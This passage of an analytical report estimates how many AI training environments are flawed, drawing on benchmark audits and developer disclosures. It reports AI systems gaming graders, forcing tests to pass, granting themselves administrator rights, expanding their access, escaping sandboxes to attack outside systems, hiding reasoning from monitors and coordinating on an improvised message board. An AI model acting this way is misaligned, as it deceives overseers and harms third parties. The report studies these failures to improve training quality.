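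Some developers therefore count the passes and also have a model read the rollouts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a judge that inspects attempts at each coding task, partly to check that failures come from difficulty and not a broken environment. In *CodeMidas*, which describes a coding-task pipeline from the Chinese company Xiaomi, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that uniform results do not reveal their cause. They drop tasks with uniform results, but they also have an agent decide whether each of four solutions meets the task description and compare its decision with the grader's. They reject the task if the comparison reveals a flaw in the grader.

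In their experiments, training on 3,000 tasks produced by this process gave better results on three coding benchmarks than training on about 8,000 tasks that hadn't been cleaned or filtered. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reviewing solutions from the effect of dropping tasks based on their pass rate.

### A worked example

OpenAI's engineers judged 34.1% of SWE-bench Pro broken, and for 9.4% of the benchmark their most common label was low test coverage. A rough calculation from these figures counts that 9.4% as false acceptance, the other 24.7% as false rejection and the remaining 65.9% as sound. This is a simplification, because some of the 24.7% had misleading instructions and many tasks had several problems. The "sound" group also includes the 445 tasks that the automated filter passed and the engineers never reviewed.

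The survival rates, which are the shares of each group that the outcome filter keeps, are assumptions and not measurements. Suppose it keeps 60% of sound tasks, 20% of those with false rejection and 80% of those with false acceptance. For 1,000 tasks, the result is:

| Group | Tasks before | Assumed survival | Tasks after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 659 | 60% | 395 | 76.0% |
| False rejection | 247 | 20% | 49 | 9.5% |
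| False acceptance | 94 | 80% | 75 | 14.5% |
| All | 1,000 | | 520 (rounded) | 100% |

Filtering by results lowers the share of flawed tasks from 34.1% to 24.0% but raises the share with false acceptance from 9.4% to 14.5%. Before filtering, more than twice as many tasks had false rejection as false acceptance, but afterwards false acceptance is more common. A developer who looked only at the total could miss that undeserved rewards had become more common.

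The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If only 30% of lenient tasks survive the upper limit, the flawed share after filtering is 16.4% and the share with false acceptance is 6.0%. If instead 40% of the tasks with false rejection survive, with the other rates unchanged from the table, the flawed share is 30.6%, not much lower than before filtering.

OpenAI's 31 cases are a reason to take the 40% figure seriously. If they were all among the 82 flawed tasks in the SWE-bench Verified audit, GPT-5.2 solved 38% of those tasks. But a task solved at least once could still have a pass rate outside a developer's limits, and memory probably helps less on private tasks.

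The starting mixture matters just as much. In TMax, 35.8% of environments were clean, 40.4% had weak graders and 23.8% had other problems. If we treat those other problems as false rejection and apply the survival rates from the table, filtering lowers the flawed share only from 64.2% to 63.3%. Outcome filtering lowers the flawed share only if flawed tasks, taken together, survive less often than clean ones, which may not happen when most flaws are weak graders.

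Filtering also affects how the 59.4% flaw rate from SWE-bench Verified applies to training. The audit covered 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with. A training filter might discard many of these, especially any that o3 never solved, which were probably the most likely to be flawed. But it might also discard most of the 362 unaudited tasks, because o3 solved them too reliably. For a model as strong as o3, the remaining tasks would then come mostly from the audited group.

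Suppose o3 never solved half of the 82 flawed tasks but solved each of the other 56 at least once. Dropping the unsolved tasks would leave 41 flawed tasks out of 97, or 42%. These solve counts are hypothetical because OpenAI did not publish pass rates for individual tasks. Still, the example shows that 59.4% could be too high for a filtered collection, and the 16.4% floor for the whole benchmark far too low.

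### Keeping only the successes

Developers can also filter individual rollouts. Barber and Denain report that labs use successful rollouts as examples for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate them. One interviewee said that a single good rollout is enough for this, while reinforcement learning needs several rollouts with different results. A founder said that labs behind the leaders tend to be more interested in supervised training because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

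When a developer trains only on rollouts that the grader accepts, a false rejection just removes a good example from the training data, while a false acceptance adds an incorrect one for the model to copy. A developer who trained on every passing patch in the SWE-Gym audit would have included the roughly one in four that were judged wrong.

Supervised training doesn't need a task to have both passing and failing rollouts, so a developer may have no reason to retire tasks with very high pass rates. Lenient tasks can then supply a disproportionate number of examples. With 64 rollouts per task, a sound task with a 20% pass rate gives about 13 examples, while a lenient task with an 80% pass rate gives about 51. The developer can limit the number of examples per task, but this doesn't help when a task's only passing rollout broke a rule. The dataset then includes that rollout and leaves out all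 the failed ones that followed the rule.

Filtering by results also misses faults that every rollout shares. *K2-Horizon* placed every project in a folder called `/workspace` in the rollouts it used for mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning. When later tested on projects stored elsewhere, the model kept looking for that folder. Tasks that didn't state the location took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%. Selecting rollouts by success could not have exposed this problem, because the folder was the same in successes and failures.

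Even a small share of reward-hacking examples can affect later training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained six models on another model's rollouts, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the earlier supervised training, two of eight models learned to hack, but their real performance levelled off instead of collapsing. These samples are too small to show that the rollouts made hacking more common, but the rollouts may have made its effects worse. Selecting rollouts by whether the model had really done the task, rather than by its reward, removed the inherited hacking. To do this, a developer needs a more reliable check than the grader that accepted the rollouts.

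## What developers have disclosed about their own environments

The most direct public evidence about a private training collection is one figure from Anthropic, which said on 31 August 2026 that it had flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix during a freeze that began in April and lasted about a month. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and Anthropic returned an environment to training only after fixing it.

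### What the 10% counts

Anthropic called the freeze because, by spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It already ran an automated review of every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each flag. The company stopped all changes to production environments, rebuilt the software they run on, and wrote a specification that environments and rewards must now meet. It also asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. Every repaired environment then had to pass a new review before entering another training run.

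The figure is a share of environments. Anthropic doesn't give the share of tasks, which could be much lower or, as in the invented example of the spreadsheet clone, much higher.

The 10% also describes the mix before the repairs. Models that Anthropic trained before the freeze may have learned from the flagged environments, while later models should have trained on fewer of them. So "the flaw rate of Anthropic's environments" could mean the rate before the repairs or the rate after them.

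Since Anthropic was already reviewing its environments, the 10% is closer to the flaw rate after a first check than to the rate in environments as delivered. The flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified are similar, because they remained after three reviewers had checked each task. But some of Anthropic's flawed environments may have already been flagged and still been waiting in the backlog.

The figure may overstate how many environments gave wrong rewards. Anthropic was introducing a new specification, and an environment that failed to meet it might still have graded every rollout correctly. Many of the grading scripts that SWE-bench Pro's maintainers rewrote may also have graded correctly. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by type of problem, so outsiders can't tell how many of the environments rewarded cheating.

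The figure could also be too low. Anthropic says that some flawed environments go undetected, and that its human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Human review removed false alarms from the automated flags on SWE-bench Pro, but it can evidently discard correct flags too. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

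On a cautious reading, at least a tenth of the environments Anthropic was using in early 2026 needed repair by its own standards. Applying that estimate to another developer, or to the environments Anthropic was using a year earlier, requires further assumptions about how those environments were made and checked.

### What the earlier checks missed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, describes how the company screened training environments for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Before training, Anthropic checked the environments for reward hacks and for instructions that did not match the reward, and it found and fixed numerous problems. However, it had "not quantified the effectiveness" of the process, and it knew from the model's bad behavior in training that some bad environments had got through.

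The number of flaws the screening finds is hard to interpret without an estimate of what share of the real flaws it catches. A long list of repairs could come from a thorough check of environments with few flaws or a weak check of environments with many.

A separate check screened for environments that might teach a model to seek power or resources. None scored highly, and manual review of the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. This is reassuring about that one risk, but an environment can pass the check and still have tests that accept wrong answers.

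Anthropic also monitored rollouts during reinforcement learning, which gave it a second check on those the grader had accepted. It used the same tools to filter examples for supervised training. Through the monitoring, Anthropic found that the model sometimes expanded its own access when something blocked it. It concluded that it had reduced the direct effects of reward hacking but had not eliminated them.

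In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The behavior had spread from other environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

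Both problems would have been hard to spot by reading environments one at a time. A prompt that mentions a reviewer isn't obviously flawed, and rewarding a model for stating its doubts seems sensible unless the model starts stating far too many. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a version of the model saved before the behaviour appeared. Going back to a saved version removes the learned behaviour from the weights, which fixing a test does not, but a developer has to notice the problem and give up all the training since that version.

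Another fault matters only when a model is learning, so it has no counterpart in public benchmark audits. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning out of training rewards so that Claude doesn't learn to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the reasoning, and traced this to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments.

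According to a news item on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic estimated in its August Risk Report that reasoning leaked into the reward calculation in 2.7% of rollouts for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic described this as a lower bound and aims to bring the rate below 0.1% with new controls. It also disclosed in the report that a bug in the training data taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours instead of teaching it to flag them. Anthropic said it caught and fixed this during training.

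*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses a case in which 8% of environments had this kind of bug. CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Redwood argues that auditing 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received would probably have caught the bug. It also speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

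The arithmetic supports Redwood's point about sampling. If 8% of samples show the bug, the chance that a random 100 include at least one with the bug is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. At 2.7% the chance is about 94%, and at 0.1% about 10%. These figures hold only if the auditor recognizes the fault on sight. That is reasonable to assume for leaked reasoning, which is visible in the grader's input, but much less so for a test that rejects an unusual correct solution.

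Leaked reasoning could also make other flaws harder to find. Monitors often catch cheating by reading what a model writes about its plans. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites 2025 OpenAI research finding that models can learn to obscure their reasoning and keep hacking when a developer builds such a monitor into the training signal. An accidental leak is a weaker pressure than deliberate training against a monitor, and the 2.7% figure doesn't show that any of Anthropic's models learned to hide anything. If one did, Anthropic's monitors would flag fewer environments while the number of flawed ones stayed the same.

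### Eighty environments chosen for their flaws

To see how flawed environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. Monitoring had caught models exploiting some of them in at least one real training run, and quality reviewers had found others to be hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to get a high score. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not do this to the same degree.

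Anthropic picked these 80 environments because they were hackable, so the count can't be used to estimate a flaw rate. Eighty would be 16% of a collection of 500 environments and 0.8% of a collection of 10,000. Anthropic may also have left other hackable environments out of the experiment.

The experiment shows that a leading developer's collection contains such environments and that the developer used some of them in real training. This is stronger evidence than any public benchmark can provide, because it doesn't rely on assuming that private tasks resemble public ones.

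An experiment that trains a model only on hackable environments doesn't show what happens when a tenth of the mix is flawed, because that model meets cheating opportunities far more often than one that also trains on sound tasks. Anthropic thinks its quality control is a major reason its production models are less likely to behave this way, but it also suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to real incidents in which Claude models attacked outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

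A follow-up investigation found only limited support for that suspicion. Anthropic searched its production models and training data for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its actions have real consequences. It found no single root cause. Rollouts from reinforcement learning contained such reasoning, but it did not become more common during training, as it probably would have if the environments had directly rewarded it. This does not rule out other flaws in the environments, and Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

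### OpenAI's unsolvable tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then reviewed millions of past rollouts and in August published its findings in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In its lessons about alignment, the report describes specific flawed training tasks and several trends, but it doesn't give a flaw rate for OpenAI's training mix.

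OpenAI says it has patched a "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed. That share covers only known hacks, so many tasks could still be open to hacks that nobody has noticed. OpenAI says it still misses some as its tasks become more complex and its models more capable. During the investigation, it found new ways the models had been gaming their training tasks.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. A flaw in the software around the task let the agent access the hidden program itself, so it copied the program into its answer and received full credit. This was a false acceptance, even though the comparison of outputs may have worked perfectly.

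Another task told an agent to publish a post on a simulated social media site and set its update time to a particular value. The interface had no way to set the time, so an agent that stayed within the tools it had been given would have failed. This agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time directly and earned the reward. The task closely resembles the invented `slugify` task that could be passed only by editing a forbidden file.

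OpenAI says it tries to fix flawed training examples, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its runs make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. That amounts to an admission that some of its training tasks can't be solved without breaking the rules, though OpenAI doesn't say how many.

The trends suggest that such tasks had an effect. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the incident. In one run, so did attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure, which were especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. We would expect cheating to increase during training if it earned reward, but the increase could also partly reflect the model becoming more capable, since a more capable model succeeds more often at whatever it tries.

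In most of the cheating that OpenAI found, models looked up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want models to find shortcuts, so the amount of cheating depends on what one counts as cheating. Looking up answers is also common on public benchmarks. Rogero cites a review by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks. An auditing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

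OpenAI reports that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the evaluation involved in the incident, even after many attempts. The people who built the evaluation had said that some tasks might be impossible, but a task that no model has solved may just be very hard. The 22% is therefore an upper limit on the share of impossible tasks, provided the grader was right about the solved ones. The figure also covers only one cybersecurity evaluation, and training tasks could be quite different.

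The unsolved tasks account for a striking share of the misbehaviour. The agents had improvised a message board for exchanging information with one another, which OpenAI never intended. Of the tasks they discussed on it, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents also spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that the longer a model worked, the more likely it was to use the message board. The ratio therefore can't separate the effect of a task being impossible from that of the extra time, though in practice impossible tasks have both effects.

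A task can also become impossible after it starts. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a January 2026 evaluation in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to investigate. The model tried eight times to end the task but had no working way to stop. It looked for other ways to finish and eventually broke into a third party's system. An auditor who checked this task beforehand could have correctly judged it solvable and still missed that the model had no working way to exit.

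OpenAI's plans for reinforcement learning focus mainly on the model's behaviour. The company intends to use reward models that discourage unsafe actions, train models to be more honest about what they did, and set thresholds for intervening when a run goes wrong. Anthropic responded to its own problems in part by re-certifying environments one by one. Penalizing cheating can help when a bad task remains in training, but a model that follows every rule still gets no reward from an impossible task.

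### From examples to rates

Developers had reported reward hacking in their training well before 2026. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published reasoning from the company's models, which Rogero reproduces. One model planned to bypass a verification function, writing, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." The task's tests evidently left room for this.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included a chapter on reward hacking and a separate review of behaviour during reinforcement learning. The company was already testing its models on impossible coding tasks, and it later corrected some of the results it had published. Anthropic dates its monitoring tools to Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model whose reward hacking it did not detect until late in training.

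In November 2025, Anthropic researchers used environments from that model's training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first gave a model documents about ways to cheat, mixed at 1% into ordinary training text, and then trained it on production coding environments vulnerable to those methods. One method ends a program early with a code that means success, so the tests appear to have passed. Another changes how the program compares values, so any answer appears correct.

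The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. According to Rogero, further training with human feedback stopped this behavior in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. As with the later set of 80, the researchers chose vulnerable environments, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how common flaws are. But it shows that real training environments had weak graders by the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which makes it unlikely that the problems Anthropic found in 2026 were entirely due to that year's rapid growth.

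The 2026 disclosures add some information, mainly from Anthropic, about how common problems are. OpenAI disclosed another example in April, which Rogero also describes. The reward model it had built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to train other models, which picked up the habit.

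Goblins are harmless, but a reward model can score answers to a huge number of prompts, and a fault in it affects all of them, even if each instruction is clear. An audit that checks tasks one at a time could miss the fault, since no single answer about a goblin looks like a grading error.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, have also studied what a model does when it believes the user wants one thing and the grader rewards another. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. This is evidence that training can shift a model's priorities toward the grader, but it doesn't show how many training tasks created such a conflict.

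Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have mostly disclosed examples and methods. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain ways of reaching GitHub during training, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. In later work, which Rogero also cites, the team found that monitoring and penalizing particular kinds of hacking reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. KwaiKAT and Reflection have described the filters they apply to their own tasks. These accounts help explain what can go wrong, but they don't show what the filters miss. The number of tasks a filter rejects is not a flaw rate either, because many of those tasks may have been rejected for being too easy or too hard.

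Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have shared non-public information about their internal models with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR's resulting report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count doesn't show how many environments are flawed, because one flawed environment could cause many incidents or none.

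### How far to trust a developer's own figure

A developer has good reasons to understate flaws in its training. Customers may lose confidence in a model that learned from broken tasks, and competitors may learn from the details. Anthropic withheld part of its April account of environment screening to protect intellectual property. Disclosure may also carry legal risks. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate if a victim of an attack by AI agents files a criminal complaint. It would then be awkward for a company to have admitted that it trained those agents on environments that rewarded cheating.

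Developers also have reasons to publicize flaws they have fixed. Anthropic gives its 10% figure in a statement where it argues that its investment in quality control has made its models safer, and a large number of repairs supports that argument. It also calls for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and the case for this is stronger if the problems look difficult. Kolochenko warned that AI companies which use such incidents for marketing and fundraising are "playing with fire". But a higher figure would make Anthropic's earlier training look worse, so it is hard to say which way these incentives would bias the number.

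Some of what Anthropic disclosed is unflattering, such as the correct flags that its reviewers dismissed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to. He found the August Risk Report mildly reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

A developer can report honestly and still be wrong. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts that it believed covered every cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude could have had internet access. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no others as serious. It also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it said that Claude attacked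 real targets because Claude believed they were simulated, but by September it thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion.

Anthropic's first count was too low, and it corrected the count because it kept looking. The count of flawed environments could be low for similar reasons. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, those that read the model's reasoning missed the most worrying one because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that look for flawed environments could make a similar mistake if a model gives a convincing excuse for cheating.

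Outsiders can sometimes force a disclosure. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, mentions another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI chose not to disclose the case until Reuters made it public. A website's owner may notice an attack, but only the developer is in a position to notice when a private grader rewards a wrong answer, so a company that stays silent about its flawed tasks runs little risk of exposure.

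A developer without a published flaw rate doesn't necessarily have cleaner environments than Anthropic. Anthropic has a figure because it reviewed its environments. A company that never ran a similar review would have nothing to report, however bad its environments were.

Independent review has so far mostly covered other questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. They worked only from the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change. The reviewers could check whether Anthropic's reasoning followed from its evidence, but they had no separate data for checking its count of flawed environments.

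METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used extensive non-public data to examine how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models reviewed was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders who see the underlying data can evidently reach a more worrying conclusion than the company on some points.

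METR also agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, whom Anthropic permits to share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators in cases like these to be able to analyse training data as well, and to examine whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular parts of reinforcement learning. Such an investigation could identify environments that taught a model to cheat. But because it would start from known misbehaviour, the environments it found would not be a random sample of the mix, like the 80 hackable environments.

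## Turning the evidence into a range

No outsider has drawn a sample from a private training mix, so an estimate of its flaw rate has to start from a public audit and adjust for the differences. Each step changes the collection that the next one applies to:

1. Fix the unit (environments, tasks or rollouts) and the kind of flaw.
2. Choose the audit whose tasks come from the most similar source.
3. Adjust for outcome filtering.
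4. Adjust for review and repair.
5. Repeat this for each domain in the mix, and weight the results by each domain's share.
6. Compare the result with what developers have disclosed.

The second step supplies a measured number, but it describes a different collection. The next three rest mostly on assumptions.

### Choosing the starting rate

SWE-bench Pro shows why an estimate must first define which kinds of flaw it counts. When Dan and colleagues reviewed the benchmark's 731 tasks, an early automated audit flagged 53% of them and two later audits flagged 27%. The team discarded 12% of the tasks, and repaired or discarded 66% in total. Someone could fairly describe any of these figures as the share of tasks with problems. Similarly, the 30% flaw rate in *ProbeAgent* falls to 5% if ambiguous output formats don't count as flaws.

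The unit in the calculation below is the task, and a flaw is anything that makes the grader reject a correct solution or accept an incorrect one.

Public training sets such as SWE-Gym match coding tasks mined from GitHub more closely than benchmarks that people have screened. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 17,861 tasks from three other training sets, including R2E-Gym. All the tasks had passed the usual before-and-after check. An AI agent wrote alternative patches for each task and ran them through the grader used in training. The agent rejected 52.5% of the tasks because the tests didn't match the description, including 30.0% where a plausible wrong patch earned full reward.

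The total is close to the 54.5% that Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym, but they counted only false rejection. The comparable figure from Liu and colleagues is about 29%, the share of tasks with tests that were too strict or off target, or with a description that omitted something the tests required. That figure may be too low, because each task has only one label and some of those labeled as having loose tests may also reject correct solutions. Still, audits of similar collections can differ by nearly a factor of two on the same kind of flaw.

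### From 24.0% to 13.6%

The filtering example started from the 34.1% flaw rate that OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-bench Pro. About 520 of the 1,000 tasks survived filtering, and 24.0% of those were flawed.

SWE-Gym offers a partial check on the assumed survival rates. Zhang and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt each task eight times. Among 1,413 tasks that it failed at least once, it never solved 54%. Tests that rejected correct solutions and weren't successfully repaired affected 71.3% of the never-solved tasks and 18.2% of the others. Dropping the never-solved tasks would therefore lower the share of tasks with this flaw from about 47% to 18%. About 18% of the flawed tasks would survive, along with 71% of the rest. These rates are fairly close to the example's assumptions of 20% for tasks with false rejection and 60% for sound tasks. But they come from one small model,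 and the comparison doesn't measure how lenient tasks fare.

Estimating a flaw's weight in training requires a different adjustment. In a 512-task training set, Zhang and colleagues replaced the never-solved tasks with ones that the model sometimes solved. The number of tasks with false rejection fell from 142 to 97, but their share of the groups with mixed results only fell from 20.4% to 19.9%. The share barely changed because the never-solved tasks had contributed almost nothing to the updates. An estimate that already counts only groups with mixed results should not get the filtering adjustment as well.

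The next adjustment is for review. If a share *f* of tasks is flawed and review removes a share *r* of those without removing any sound ones, the remaining flaw rate is

*f*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *fr*)

With *f* at 24.0% and *r* assumed to be 50%, the estimated flaw rate is 13.6%, or about 62 of the 458 remaining tasks. If the developer repairs the flawed tasks it catches instead of discarding them, the collection keeps all 520 tasks and the rate is 12.0%.

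How much developers can repair depends on the flaw and on the standard for accepting a repair. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 91.7% of the tasks where a wrong patch had passed. A small model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the same model trained with the original tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. This suggests that most of the repairs improved the reward. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix false rejections by adding the missing requirement, but fewer than a third of their attempts succeeded.

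The assumption that review removes half the flawed tasks is not based on a measurement. Some methods do much better, such as the automatic repair in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, which cut the rate of wrongly approved impossible tasks by about four fifths. Other checks miss many flaws. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team compared its automated judge of coding tasks with human labels and found that its precision was 73 to 79% on whether the tests match the instruction. If a positive verdict means that they match, as the measure's name suggests, people disagreed with the judge on 21 to 27% of the tasks it passed.

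### Which assumption matters most

Each row below changes one input and holds the others fixed. The starting rates come from audits, and the other values are assumptions chosen to test the result.

| Input changed | Values tried | Flawed share after review |
|---|---|---|
| Starting audit | SWE-bench Verified's floor of 16.4%, or TMax's 64.2% | 3.2% or 46.3% |
| Flawed tasks that review removes | 90% or none | 3.1% or 24.0% |
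| Sound tasks that survive filtering | 80% or 40% | 10.6% or 19.1% |
| Tasks with false rejection that survive filtering | 10% or 40% | 11.2% or 18.0% |
| Tasks with false acceptance that survive filtering | 30% or 90% | 8.9% or 14.5% |

The choice of audit affects the range most, followed by how many flaws the review catches. The low starting rate counts only nearly impossible tasks, and the calculation treats all of them as false rejections. The high starting rate comes from command-line tasks where weak graders are the main problem.

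For coding tasks, these choices give a range of about 3 to 46%, and changing several inputs at once would widen it. Less extreme choices give roughly 10 to 25%, but no measurement of a private collection shows that these middle values are more likely.

The total flaw rate can also hide which kinds of flaws remain. Suppose review removes 80% of the tasks with false rejection but only 20% of those with false acceptance, because people spot unfair tests more easily than missing ones. The flaw rate is then 15.0%, close to the earlier 13.6%, but about six in seven of the flawed tasks have graders that accept wrong solutions.

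### Mathematics and office work

Suppose coding makes up 30% of the tasks in a mix, and 13.6% of those coding tasks are flawed. If the other 70% are mathematics tasks with an assumed flaw rate of 5%, the overall rate is

0.3 × 13.6% + 0.7 × 5% = 7.6%

If the other 70% are office tasks with an assumed rate of 30%, the overall rate is 25.1%. Applying the coding rate to the whole mix would give nearly twice the true figure in the first case and slightly more than half of it in the second.

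Public audits don't provide reliable rates to replace these assumptions. Wang and colleagues found similar rates for mathematics and coding and a much higher one for professional work. But those rates come mostly from reading the tasks, and Epoch AI found far more errors when it reviewed FrontierMath.

The weights also have to match the unit. If coding makes up 30% of tasks but gets half of the rollouts, an estimate of the flawed share of rollouts has to weight coding at 50%.

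### Comparing with a disclosed figure

The coding estimate of 13.6% is close to the share of environments Anthropic flagged in its production mix, which was over 10%. This doesn't confirm the estimate, because a calculation that can give anything from 3 to 46% could easily land near a published figure by chance. The match would be stronger evidence if someone had set the inputs from independent measurements before seeing Anthropic's number.

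The two figures also measure different things. Anthropic's covers environments of all kinds that a review flagged, while the 13.6% covers coding tasks that still had flaws after a review.

Any flagged share needs a further correction, because reviewers miss some flaws and flag some sound environments. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction. Sensitivity is the share of flawed environments that the review flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it passes. The flagged share then consists of correct and false flags:

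flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Anthropic hasn't published the sensitivity or specificity of its review. For a flagged share of 10%, three invented pairs of values give very different results:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share |
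|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 97% | 12.3% |
| 40% | 100% | 25.0% |

In the first row, false flags account for nearly half of the flagged environments. In the last row, every flag is correct, but the review misses 60% of the flawed environments. Anthropic's reviewers lowered the sensitivity of the whole process by dismissing correct flags.

The formula can also rule out some combinations. With 10% flagged and a review that does better than chance, a specificity below 90% gives a negative true share, because false flags alone would exceed 10%.

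*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI judges, using a labelled set of examples to estimate their accuracy. If the set is small, the corrected figure can be very uncertain. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of pregnant participants in a survey tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV.

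The auditor's accuracy figures must also apply to the collection being estimated. If an auditor catches most flaws in coding tasks but few in office work, a single average sensitivity will give the wrong estimate for a collection with a different mix of the two. Correcting each domain's flaw rate separately, before weighting the domains, avoids this error.

For flaw auditors, precision is often easier to find than specificity. It is the share of flags that are correct, and it leads to another form of the correction:

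true share = flagged share × precision / sensitivity

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Wang and colleagues' automated auditor found 14 of 21 known problems, a sensitivity of 67%. People also checked 11 of its other findings and fully agreed with eight, a precision of 73%. If Anthropic's review had been equally accurate and flagged 10% of environments, about 11% would actually be flawed, because misses and false flags would nearly cancel out. These accuracy figures come from small samples and count findings, not environments, so the 11% is only an illustration.

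### Four readings of the public rates

One approach is to assume that private environments have about the same flaw rates as public ones, since keeping a task private doesn't fix its tests. Rajan comes closest to this view, presenting rates from SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym as evidence about "code RL environments" in general. The assumption is reasonable for a developer that mines repositories automatically, uses the same checks as the public collections and does little further review. Even then, the estimate needs adjusting for outcome filtering.

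The public rates could instead be an upper bound, because developers can afford better checks. Zhang and colleagues' audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, excluding some of the model runs, while vendors usually charge $200 or more for a task. The audit also improved training. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. Simply dropping the tasks that were never solved did not produce a similar gain.

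A published flaw rate is an upper bound for a private collection only if the developer runs both alternative solutions and wrong ones through its graders, then fixes or removes what fails. The public audit must also have found nearly all of the benchmark's flaws. Many published rates are lower bounds, so a private collection's flaw rate could be below the benchmark's true rate but above the published one.

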